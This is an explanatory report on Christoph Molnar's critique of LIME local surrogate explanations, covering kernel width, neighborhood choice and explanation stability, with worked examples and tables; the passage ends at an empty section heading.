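# Christoph Molnar's Assessment of LIME and Local Surrogate Explanations

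## How LIME explains a prediction, and what Molnar concludes about it

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine learning model. It fits a simple model, often a linear regression with a handful of terms, to the complex model's predictions near the case being explained, called the instance of interest. The simple model is called a local surrogate, and its terms serve as the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and designed it to work with any model. They treat the complex model as a black box, so a user can feed it inputs and collect its predictions but does not need to see its inner workings.

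Christoph Molnar is a statistician who wrote the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. He began it as a side project while working in clinical research, and it later led him to a PhD on the subject. He announced the third edition in March 2025 in his newsletter, *Mindful Modeler*. In the book, he weighs the pros and cons of every method he covers, and in its *Introduction* he accepts that statisticians' reputation for being very critical applies to him.

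People usually need an explanation of a single prediction when they have to act on it or want to contest it. In *Goals of Interpretability*, another chapter of the book, Molnar gives the example of a person whose loan application a machine learning system has rejected, and who needs some justification for the decision in order to contest it. He also describes officials who receive a forecast of unusually low water supply and may want to check the reasons behind it before they issue drought plans. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose software predicts flu. If the doctor can see that sneezing and headache counted toward the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counted against it, the doctor can use medical knowledge to help decide whether to trust the prediction.

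A model's predictions need explaining even when its accuracy score is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The same classifier was right only 57.3% of the time on web pages gathered separately.

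### The procedure

LIME runs in six steps.

1. Choose the instance of interest.
2. Generate perturbed samples, which are artificial data points. For a text, each one is a copy of the original with some words missing.
3. Feed every perturbed sample to the black-box model and record its prediction.
4. Weight each sample by its proximity to the instance of interest, so that close variants count for more than distant ones. The region whose samples count in the fit is the neighborhood.
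5. Fit a simple model with at most K features to the recorded predictions, using these weights.
6. Read the coefficients. A positive one marks a feature that raised the prediction in this neighborhood, a negative one a feature that lowered it.

Molnar's 2025 chapter on the method, *LIME*, condenses the procedure into a formula that follows the original of 2016:

explanation(x) = argmin { L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) }, with g ∈ G

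Here x is the instance of interest and f is the black-box model. G is a family of simple models, such as all possible linear regressions, and g is one of them. The proximity measure πₓ sets the weight of each perturbed sample and so determines how large the neighborhood is. The loss L measures how far the predictions of g are from those of f on the weighted samples. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of nonzero coefficients in a regression. "Argmin" selects the g with the smallest sum of loss and complexity.

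Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the general terms as follows:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all perturbed samples. Each sample has two forms. The black-box model takes z as input, while z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which words or image patches are present. D is a distance and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A surrogate with a low loss has high local fidelity, meaning it closely matches the black-box model within the neighborhood. It may still be badly wrong elsewhere, and a feature that matters locally may hardly matter for the model as a whole.

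The formula trades fidelity against simplicity, but Molnar notes in *LIME* that in practice the method only minimizes the loss. The user sets the complexity beforehand by choosing K, the maximum number of features in the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues express this limit by setting Ω(g) to infinity for any model with more than K features. A small K makes the explanation easy to read, though a larger one may follow the black-box model more closely.

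Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients. At a high enough λ, every coefficient is zero. As λ falls, features enter the model until there are K. LIME then sets the final coefficients with a least-squares fit that keeps the proximity weights but drops the penalty.

### A spam comment, worked through

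Molnar illustrates the steps with 1,956 comments on five YouTube music videos, each carrying a hand-assigned label of spam or legitimate. His black-box model is a deep decision tree. It gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. Splitting the comment at the spaces yields seven "words", counting the smiley, and removing some of them at random produces variants like these five:

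| Words removed | Words left | Weight | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Christmas", "my", "channel!" | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| "For", "my", "channel!" | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| "For", "channel!" | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| "Christmas", "Song" | 5 of 7 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| "Christmas" | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

In this example, the weight is 1 minus the share of words removed, which is simpler than the exponential formula above. The variant in the top row is missing three of the seven words, so its weight is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. A variant missing one word has a weight of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86.

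The probability is 0.99 in both rows that keep "channel!" and 0.17 in all three that drop it. Five rows are not quite enough to show that "channel!" alone explains the difference, because the two spam rows are also the only ones that contain both "For" and "my". A real run therefore needs many more samples. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 in their tests on product reviews.

In Molnar's full run, the surrogate gives "channel!" a weight of 6.18 and gives zero to the other two words in his results table, "visit" and the smiley. The weight is a change in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression works, since a probability cannot change by more than 1. A spam probability of 0.99 has log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60, and one of 0.17 has log-odds of ln(0.17/0.83) = −1.59. Their difference before rounding is 6.18, which means that keeping the word multiplies the odds of spam by roughly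 480. A linear surrogate fitted directly to the probabilities would have given the same word a weight of 0.99 − 0.17 = 0.82, so readers need to know which kind of surrogate produced a LIME weight to interpret its size.

Molnar also runs the method on a legitimate comment, "PSY is a good guy", which has a spam probability of 0.17. He reports zero weight for every word, because removing any of them leaves the predicted class unchanged. This explanation is correct but nearly useless, since the comment may well have passed as legitimate because it lacks a word like "channel". LIME for text can't test that because it only deletes words.

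The spam comment is also an easy case because the tree's prediction for it depends on a single word. A surrogate with that one term reproduces every sample exactly, and any other set of positive weights would have led to the same coefficient. The way proximity is measured therefore makes no difference here, although it does for most tables of numbers.

### Tables and images

Tabular data have one row per instance and one column per feature, and there is no obvious way to delete a person's age or income from a row. LIME instead draws a new value for each numerical feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. In *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a chapter that Molnar supervised, Gruber and Kopper suggest switching categories at random for categorical features.

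The perturbed samples therefore scatter around the center of the training data, which may lie far from the instance of interest. Molnar calls this problematic in *LIME*, but he also sees a benefit. A wide scatter makes it more likely that some samples receive a different prediction, and without such differences the surrogate has nothing to fit. As a result, only the weights make a tabular explanation local, and Molnar considers the choice of neighborhood the biggest problem with the method. Drawing each feature separately also ignores correlations, so some samples describe cases that would hardly ever occur.

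Molnar's tabular example is a random forest that classifies penguins as female or male from body measurements. With K set to 2, the explanations for two birds associate higher body mass and a longer bill with a lower probability of being female. The chart shows each feature's effect, which is its coefficient multiplied by the bird's value for that feature, so a feature measured in large numbers can have a long bar despite a small coefficient.

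For images, LIME switches patches of similar neighboring pixels ("superpixels") on and off, typically painting the switched-off patches gray, because changing single pixels would seldom change the prediction. Verena Haunschmid, who wrote this part of Molnar's chapter, applies the method to a photograph of home-baked bread in a bowl, which a neural network labels "Bagel" with a probability of 0.77. The label is wrong, since the loaves have no hole, but she finds the highlighted regions reasonable. Ribeiro and colleagues note that superpixels cannot explain some behavior, such as that of a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

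### What Molnar credits the method with

The first strength Molnar lists in *LIME* is flexibility. A team whose readers understand decision trees best can keep explaining predictions with small trees even after it replaces the underlying model. The surrogate can also use features that the black-box model does not use. For example, a text classifier may run on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no plain meaning, while its explanation refers to the presence or absence of words. LIME is also one of the few methods that work on tables, text and images, and free software in Python and R makes it easy to use.

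He also values how short LIME's explanations are. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter from an earlier edition, he draws on research about how people explain things to each other and concludes that a good explanation gives one to three reasons, even when the world is more complicated. He adds that LIME does this well. People also prefer contrastive explanations, which account for why one outcome occurred instead of another. He praises LIME less strongly on this point, calling its explanations "possibly contrastive" in the 2025 chapter.

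The remaining strength is the fidelity measure, which shows how closely the surrogate matches the black-box model on the weighted samples. Molnar thinks this gives a good idea of how reliable the explanation is within the neighborhood. A low score means that a linear surrogate approximates the model poorly even there. But the score depends on the same samples and weights as the surrogate, so a high score cannot show that the neighborhood was a sensible choice.

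Experiments support some of this. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any instance, so they knew the right answer in advance. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average. They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. After the students saw LIME's explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

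The same students answered both times, so part of the change may come from seeing the pictures again, but the shift is large. A bigger limitation is that these experiments used only text and images, where a perturbed sample is the original with pieces missing. They don't show how well LIME works on tabular data, where Molnar sees the main problem.

### "Very promising", with many problems to solve

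In *LIME*, Molnar calls local surrogate models, with LIME as a concrete implementation, "very promising". But he adds that the method is still in development and that "many problems need to be solved before it can be safely applied", and he recommends using it "only with great care". Besides the neighborhood problem, he objects that explanations can change when one repeats the sampling, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. He also objects that a data scientist can manipulate explanations to hide a model's biases. He treats having to fix K in advance as a minor complaint.

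Molnar's praise for LIME and his serious objections to it can be reconciled because they mostly concern different things. Apart from the fidelity measure, he praises the form of the explanations and the range of models and data LIME covers. His serious objections are about whether the explanations are right, since an explanation can be short, readable and available for any model and still name the wrong features.

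Molnar's verdict dates back at least to an early edition, whose version of this chapter, *Local Surrogate (LIME)*, closes with almost identical words. In March 2025, when LIME was nine years old, he still described it as being in development. But because the sentence is almost unchanged, it is weak evidence of how he judges the research published in between.

Elsewhere in the chapter, the 2025 text adds a mention of manipulation and omits an early passage on suitable uses. In that passage, Molnar wrote that he saw LIME as better suited to applications where the recipient is a lay person or someone with very little time. He did not see it as suited to compliance work, where the law might require a full explanation of a prediction, because a short list of reasons is incomplete. He also thought it useful to have all the reasons instead of a few when debugging.

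The 2025 chapter does not include this guidance, but *Methods Overview*, a chapter new to the third edition, has related remarks. Molnar writes there that local methods in general can help with debugging unusual predictions, such as the one with the largest error, and he makes no exception for LIME. He is still wary of using LIME to justify decisions, but now because it is itself a kind of model placed on top of the model it explains. He writes that this means it "may not be as suitable" when the stakes are high.

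## Choosing the neighborhood

In *LIME*, Molnar calls the choice of neighborhood "an unsolved problem" for tabular data and for this reason recommends the method only with great care. Only the sample weights make an explanation local for this kind of data, so the explanation depends on how LIME draws samples and measures distance, and on how the kernel turns distance into weight.

### Samples, distances and the default width

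LIME draws each feature separately, so the samples lose any correlation between features. Suppose two normally distributed features, such as two body measurements of the same animal, have a correlation of 0.9. With independent draws, about 5% of the samples lie more than one standard deviation above the mean on one feature and more than one below it on the other. In the real data, fewer than 1 case in 100,000 would look like that. The black-box model has to extrapolate for these samples, and the surrogate is still fitted to its predictions.

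Molnar also doubts that distances on different features are comparable. Standardizing the data puts every feature in units of standard deviation, but a change of one standard deviation in age may not affect the prediction as much as the same change in income. The distance gives a feature that the model doesn't use the same weight as one that determines the prediction.

Molnar worries most about the kernel width. LIME's Python code sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, which gives 0.75 for one feature and 7.5 for a hundred. He compares this line of code to an elephant in the living room and asks where the 0.75 comes from. The R version defaults to the square root itself, which is a third wider.

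The software also takes the square root of the weight in the 2016 formula. A sample at distance d therefore gets the weight exp(−d²/2w²), where w is the width. Other authors write the kernel differently, so a width of 0.5 in one study may not give the same weights as 0.5 in another.

### A slope that changes sign

Molnar's example has a single feature, x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. In the code behind his figure, the model's prediction is (x + 2)² up to x = 1 and 10 − x − 0.05x² beyond it. The prediction climbs steeply to about 9 and then declines gently. The instance of interest is x = 1.6, just past the peak. Molnar draws surrogate lines for the widths 0.1, 0.75 and 2. The slopes below are this report's own calculations, which assume an unlimited number of samples and include two additional widths.

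| Kernel width | Share of weight left of x = 1 | Slope of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | −1.16 |
| 0.5 | 13% | −0.32 |
| 0.6 | 18% | −0.02 |
| 0.75 | 24% | +0.34 |
| 2 | 47% | +0.96 |

The sign flips because the surrogate's slope is essentially a weighted average of the curve's slopes, and the curve is much steeper where it rises than where it declines. At a width of 0.75, the rising side gets only 24% of the weight, but its average slope is about 5.1, so it contributes +1.25. The declining side gets the other 76% and contributes −0.89, because its average slope is only about −1.2. A tiny drop in the curve at x = 1 subtracts another 0.02, which leaves a slope of +0.34.

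LIME's default width of 0.75 would give a positive slope of about +0.92. The software standardizes the data first, so this width corresponds to 2.25 on the scale of this example.

Molnar asks whether the "true" effect at x = 1.6 is negative, positive or zero. The narrowest kernel recovers the derivative there, −1.16, which is the right answer for very small changes in x but a poor guide to larger ones. Raising x from 1.6 to 2.6 lowers the prediction from 8.27 to 7.06. Lowering x to 0.6 also lowers it, to 6.76, so no single slope describes both changes.

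The derivative is even less useful for a random forest, whose prediction stays constant between splits. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so an extremely narrow kernel would make every feature look irrelevant. The kernel width determines the range of changes the explanation covers, so a LIME weight is hard to interpret without it.

The sign of a coefficient can also change with the width for text data. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives an example of a word whose coefficient is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. But the default width for text is 25, far above that range, which supports Molnar's decision to limit his complaint to tabular data.

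### Why more features make it worse

Molnar writes that the problem gets worse with many features, and the default width shows why. For an instance at the mean of p independent, standardized features, the squared distance to a sample is p on average. The squared default width is 0.5625p, so a typical sample has a weight of exp(−p/1.125p) = exp(−0.89), or about 0.41, however many features there are.

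With one feature, the weights vary a lot, from 1 for a sample at the mean to 0.03 for one two standard deviations away. With 100 features, about two-thirds of the samples have weights between 0.36 and 0.47. Weights this similar hardly affect the fit, so the surrogate describes the model as a whole.

The effect is easier to see for an unusual instance. Under the same assumptions, the next table shows the center and spread of the weighted samples on one feature, for an instance two standard deviations above the mean on that feature. Without weights, the center would be 0 and the spread 1.

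| Number of features | Default width | Center of the weighted samples | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 7.50 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

With 100 features, the "neighborhood" of this instance is almost the same as the full data set.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, reach a similar result for the Python package's default settings. By default, the package cuts each numerical feature into four bins with equal shares of the data and records only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the instance. The distance depends on the number of features whose bins differ. They prove that, as the width grows, a feature's coefficient approaches 4/3 of the difference between the model's average prediction when the feature lies in the instance's bin and its average prediction over all samples. The instance affects this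 value only through the bin it falls into. They write that when the default width is large, it has the same effect as giving every sample a weight of 1.

They still consider the default satisfactory. Very narrow kernels push all coefficients toward zero, and in their test on wine data one coefficient changed sign as the width varied. They therefore advise large widths. This is compatible with Molnar's view, because a wide kernel avoids these problems by producing a more global explanation than LIME is meant to give.

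### Kopper's experiments

In *LIME and Neighborhood*, a 2019 student project that Molnar supervised, Kopper tested the effect of the width using the R package without binning. In the first experiment, a random forest had learned a wave-shaped relationship between one feature and the outcome. For an instance on a falling stretch of the wave, a width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the curve, while a width of 2 gave an average slope of 0.64. Every width of 0.5 or more produced a line that followed the overall trend.

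Kopper then simulated data with three correlated features, so that he knew the right coefficients. When the model was linear everywhere, LIME recovered them with any kernel width that was not too small. Next, he gave the first feature a slope of 5 for values below 5 and a slope of 0 above. LIME found the right local slope only for widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7, and the upper limit varied from instance to instance. Wider kernels moved the estimate toward 2.5, the average of the two slopes, while narrower ones gave erratic coefficients. When he let a feature's slope change twice, from −4 to 3 to −3, the usable range of widths shrank further.

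Kopper could identify these ranges only because he knew the answer. With real data, he had to look for a width large enough that LIME selected the same features on repeated runs, but small enough that it did not just select the globally important ones. He trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and used LIME to find the three most influential features at widths from almost 0 to 20.

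For one day, Molnar found a fairly clear local explanation at widths between 0.5 and 1, consisting of temperature, wind speed and the weather situation. He found no such range for several other days, whose explanations were unstable at small widths and became global as soon as they stabilized. He examined only a few days from one data set, and without known coefficients he could not tell whether even the clear explanations were correct. But the result fits his simulations, in which more complicated models had a narrower range of good widths.

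Kopper's reassuring result for linear models depends on leaving the features unbinned. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had earlier studied a binned version of LIME that measures ordinary distances between samples, in *Explaining the Explainer*. They proved that for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's partial derivatives, so LIME does pick up features that matter. But the proportionality factor differs between features and depends on the width. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation, although it matters as much as the first.

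Garreau and von Luxburg showed in their later paper that the package's default distance measure removes this dependence on the width for linear models. But the number of bins can cause the same problem. For an instance near the middle of evenly spread data, changing from four bins to five pushed all the coefficients close to zero.

### Replacing the kernel width

By default, Molnar's R package, iml, weights each data point by its Gower proximity to the instance instead of using the kernel. Gower proximity is a similarity score between 0 and 1 for data that mix numbers and categories. It compares the two points feature by feature, dividing numerical differences by the feature's range, and averages the results. The package also fits the surrogate to the original data instead of artificial samples, which keeps the correlations between features. This works well only if enough real cases lie near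 the instance, as the lecture slides *LIME Pitfalls* point out.

Users of Gower proximity still have to choose the size of the neighborhood. The package's manual page, R Documentation's *LocalModel*, lists "no kernel width to tune" as an advantage, but it also describes gower.power, an exponent that controls the neighborhood's size. If two data points have proximities of 0.8 and 0.5, the nearer one counts 1.6 times as much as the other at the default exponent of 1, and about 110 times as much at an exponent of 10.

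Leaving the exponent at 1 does not solve the problem either, because distant points still get substantial weight. Kopper tested Gower distance in the R lime package, which at the time applied no kernel to it. With this setup, LIME acted as a global surrogate and failed to recover the true local coefficients. He did not test iml, but its default weights fall just as slowly with distance.

### Letting the fit choose the width

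In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) have the user set a target fit instead of a kernel width. Fit is measured by R², the share of the variation in the black-box model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. A search then looks for the largest width that still reaches the target. They reason that a wider kernel usually lowers the fit but makes the explanation more stable, so this width gives the most stability for the chosen fit.

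They tried this on a model of mortality risk built from the health records of 14,407 people, with a target of 0.9. The best width differed between the two people they examined, which is evidence against using one default width for every instance. An extra year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk of a 65-year-old and 0.79 points to that of a 49-year-old. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

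On Molnar's curve, a target R² of 0.9 would work well, giving a width between 0.25 and 0.3 and a slope of about −1.1, close to the derivative. A low target would be risky because R² does not fall steadily as the width grows. It drops to almost zero at a width of 0.6, where the surrogate is flat, then climbs to about 0.35 at a width of 2. A user who accepted an R² of 0.3 would get a wide kernel with a positive slope. Visani and colleagues warn that low targets make explanations more global, but their method assumes a steady fall in fit. They give no reason for 0.9 beyond calling it reasonable.

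### Sampling somewhere else

A narrower kernel may not be enough if the samples are in the wrong place. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that sampling from the whole data set hides features that matter only locally behind those that matter everywhere. Their alternative for classifiers, Local Surrogate, searches outward from the instance for the nearest point that the model assigns to another class. It then draws all its samples evenly from a ball around that point. Since the ball straddles the boundary between the classes, this also addresses Molnar's worry that samples close to the instance may all receive the same prediction.

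They compared it with standard LIME and with a version whose kernel width they had reduced and tuned for each data set. The scores measure how well each surrogate reproduced a random forest's classifications in a small region around the instance, where 1 is perfect.

| Data set | LIME, default width | LIME, reduced width | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons (artificial) | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
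| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width nearly closed the gap on the artificial data, which have only two features. On the four real data sets, tuning raised the default score by at most 0.03 and once lowered it, while moving the samples raised it by 0.10 to 0.18. This suggests that much of the neighborhood problem comes from the sampling, and Kopper reached the same view after his own experiments.

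But Local Surrogate needs a radius for its ball, and Laugel and colleagues set it to 0.3 without giving a general rule for choosing it. The method also answers a different question, because its surrogate describes the boundary nearest to the instance. This suits a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision. It is less suited to explaining why a model gave a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.80, and it does not apply directly to models that predict a number.

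### Whether "unsolved" still holds

Researchers have proposed many other repairs. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list 48 variants of LIME and link 11 of them to problems of locality. They found no established standard for evaluating the variants. Code was available for only about half of the variants, and many papers compared their method only with the original LIME. This makes it hard to know which repair works best, even where each improves on the default.

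*Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice of a reasonable kernel width as still under discussion. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) list the kernel width, the distance measure and the perturbation method among the settings that make LIME hard to tune. Their method replaces the linear surrogate with a more flexible one but still uses a kernel width.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) go further and drop the kernel. They consider a model that uses one pair of features when a switching feature is negative and another pair when it is positive. LIME has trouble identifying which pair matters for a given instance because its samples fall on both sides of the switch. Their method instead groups cases for which the same features matter and explains each case through its group. The user then has to choose a clustering method and a similarity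 measure for assigning new cases.

Molnar's word "unsolved" is therefore still accurate in the sense that no generally accepted rule exists for choosing the neighborhood, but some methods do improve on the default. OptiLIME gives an explicit reason for its width, and Local Surrogate was clearly more faithful near the instance in its authors' tests. The user still has to choose a target or a radius, but that choice is at least easier to state and defend than an unexplained 0.75.

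### Trying several widths

Molnar advises users to "try different kernel settings and see for yourself if the explanations make sense", and says that, unfortunately, he has nothing better to offer. The first part of this advice, trying different settings, is sound, because anyone who tried widths of 0.5 and 0.75 on his curve would see the slope change sign and know not to rely on either value alone.

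The second half is weaker because an explanation can make sense and still be wrong. Acting in good faith, an analyst who expects x to raise the prediction will find the slope at 0.75 sensible, while one who expects the opposite will prefer the slope at 0.5. The test can also reject correct explanations. The newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on words from message headers, and a user who kept adjusting the width until words about religion appeared in the explanation would have missed the fault that LIME had found.

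A safer approach would be to choose a range of widths before looking at any explanation, and then report which features keep their sign and rank across that range. Kopper's rule of taking the smallest width that gives stable coefficients also avoids judging an explanation by its plausibility. For some days in his bicycle data, the rule would have led to a global explanation, which the user would need to present as global.

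## Checking whether the explanation is stable

Even when the neighborhood is fixed, LIME often gives different explanations for the same instance because each run draws new perturbed samples. In *LIME*, Molnar reports this from his own experience. He also cites *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) as evidence that two almost identical instances can receive different explanations. He calls the instability "another really big problem" and tells users to be very critical of the explanations.

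The distinction matters in practice. More samples reduce resampling instability, while input sensitivity can remain however many samples LIME draws.

### Comparing neighboring instances

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure input sensitivity with a local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within 0.1 of x

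Here e(x) is the list of feature weights that explains instance x, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference. If moving an instance by 0.05 changes its weights by 0.2, the ratio is 4. No value of L is ideal for every purpose, so they use it only to compare methods.

A search routine looks for the maximum by trying one neighbor after another, using the earlier ratios to pick the next. LIME is slow to run, and so is SHAP, a rival method that divides a prediction among the features. The search therefore used only 40 evaluations per point for these two methods, compared with 200 for faster ones. With only 40 evaluations, it can miss the worst neighbor.

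On artificial data with two features, LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between some neighboring points. Molnar mentions only "a simulated setting", but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also trained random forests on several standard sets of real data. In data on Boston house prices, for example, they found two extremely similar cases with very different explanations.

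They also examined COMPAS, a data set on the risk that defendants will reoffend. Its features are categories, which nobody can change by a tiny amount, so they compared about 600 real test cases with each other, using logistic regression as the model. They then added faint noise to images of handwritten digits. The neural network's predicted probabilities hardly changed, but the explanations changed under every method they tried. LIME's changed the most, which they attributed to its use of a few large superpixels.

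### What the ratio picks up

The Lipschitz estimate L suits a method that always gives the same output for the same input. LIME samples randomly, so some of the measured change is noise. Suppose two runs differ by 0.05 through sampling alone. If the instances are 0.01 apart, that noise produces a ratio of 5 even when the explanation has no real sensitivity to the input. If they are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 50. Because the search keeps the largest ratio, it tends to select neighbors so close that noise dominates. Repeated runs on the same instance would show how much of L is noise, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no such baseline.

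LIME's default bins can produce a large ratio too. For example, a model's prediction might equal its only feature, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and cut into four bins. Garreau and von Luxburg's wide-kernel formula gives a coefficient of −0.50 for an instance at 0.249 and −0.17 for one at 0.251, because they fall into different bins. The ratio is 167, even though the model is linear.

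Sometimes the explanation should change between nearby points. Molnar's curve peaks at x = 1, and its slope is +5.9 at x = 0.95 and −1.1 at x = 1.05. A faithful explanation with a very narrow kernel has to change sign between these points, and its ratio of about 70 describes the model correctly. The predictions at the two points, 8.70 and 8.89, are almost the same, so similar predictions don't always mean that the explanations should be similar.

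Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. They think an explanation used for debugging should probably include the noise, while one used to understand the phenomenon the model predicts should leave it out and may need to be more stable than the model. A developer can therefore treat a sudden change in the explanation as a clue, but an applicant who wants to know what generally matters for a loan needs an explanation that holds for similar applicants.

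Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues prove a limit on input sensitivity for a simplified LIME in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). Their version draws samples from a normal distribution around the instance and weights them equally. With unlimited samples, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input cannot exceed G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the spread of the samples. If G is 10, the limit is 10 for a spread of 0.5 and 50 for a spread of 0.1. A wider neighborhood makes explanations more alike by averaging over more of the model. The theorem gives no such limit for a random forest, because its predictions jump at each split.

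### Repeating the same explanation

Resampling instability is easier to test, because the user only has to run LIME again. Gruber did this systematically in *LIME and Sampling*. His chapter, which Molnar supervised, came out of a seminar at LMU Munich in summer 2019. In most of his experiments, Gruber explained ten instances ten times each and averaged the standard deviations of the weights. He used data on Boston house prices and daily bicycle rentals, with all the rental features converted to categories.

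More samples made the weights steadier in every setting, and so did a smoother model. When Gruber moved step by step from a random forest with a single tree to one with 91 trees and larger end nodes, the weights varied less. He then made the model progressively less smooth using XGBoost, a method that adds trees to correct the errors of earlier ones. The explanations became less steady as long as additional trees kept reducing the error on the training data. Overfitting makes the prediction surface more jagged, so a line fitted to it depends heavily on where the samples fall.

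The number of features had no clear effect on how stable the weights were. Binning numerical features, the default in the R package, consistently gave less stable weights than drawing values from a smooth estimate of each feature's distribution. In a separate comparison on the housing data, the weights varied over wider ranges for an extreme outlier than for the average case.

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, found a similar link between smooth models and low input sensitivity. Their proofs cover SHAP and several other methods but not LIME.

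For some models, LIME gives stable explanations without special care. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS risk scores and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. LIME consistently selected the same five features, including age, race and the number of prior offenses. On artificial data with eight features, however, the selected features could vary between runs.

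*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, July 2026) shows the same contrast in applied work. Nanduri and colleagues repeated each LIME explanation ten times with different random seeds. The explanations were very consistent for a neural network that detects power line faults from six current and voltage readings, but more variable for a network that predicts buildings' energy use, especially near the boundaries between building types. They attribute the consistency to the fault detector's smooth, nearly linear behavior, which agrees with Gruber's results. They describe these LIME results in words, and their stability score of 0.998 for fault detection is for SHAP.

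### How narrow kernels cause noise

A narrow kernel gives most samples almost no weight, so the surrogate depends on the few that happen to land close to the instance. The effective number of samples expresses this loss. It is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an average as precise as the weighted ones. For an instance at the mean of d independent, standardized features, the effective share is

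[1 − 1/(w² + 1)²]^(d/2)

where w is the kernel width. With d = 10 and w = 0.5, the bracket equals 1 − 1/1.5625 = 0.36, and 0.36⁵ is about 0.006. LIME then draws 5,000 samples but gets the precision of about 30, from which it has to estimate ten slopes and an intercept.

This formula and the next table are this report's own calculations, for unbinned features. The last column concerns another problem, the penalty in the final fit. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a fit without one, but the software's default surrogate is a ridge regression with a penalty of 1, as *Green LIME* points out. The penalty pulls coefficients toward zero, and does so strongly when the sum of the sample weights is very small.

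| Kernel width, 10 features | Effective samples out of 5,000 | Share of a linear model's slope left after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 360 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,190 | 99% |
| 2.37 (Python default) | 4,460 | almost 100% |

At a width of 0.5, a user would need about 165,000 samples to get the precision of 1,000 effective samples. For an instance two standard deviations from the mean on just one feature, the 30 effective samples fall to about 7, which fits Gruber's result for the outlier.

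The formula may also explain why Gruber saw no effect from the number of features. He kept the R package's default width, which is the square root of that number and a third wider than the Python default in the table. As the number of features rises from two to twelve, this width grows from 1.41 to 3.46 and the effective share rises from 89% to 97%. At a fixed width of 0.5, the share would fall from 36% to 0.2%. The default therefore avoids much of the noise but makes the explanation less local.

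Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, describe the same problem for images. In their formula, a sample's weight depends on how many superpixels are missing. At a kernel width of 0.25, removing one superpixel out of 20 lowers the weight from 1 to about 10⁻⁷. A typical sample lacks half of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The regularization penalty then dominates the fit and pushes the explanation toward zero.

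*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that image explanations converge as the number of samples increases, even without a penalty. But the number of samples enough to guarantee this grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies the number of samples by 128. The number also grows exponentially as the kernel narrows. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real images may need far fewer samples.

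A small neighborhood doesn't have to produce noisy explanations if the samples are drawn close to the instance. Agarwal and colleagues sampled around the instance without a kernel, and found in their experiments that a smaller spread made the explanations stabilize faster.

### Drawing more samples, or better ones

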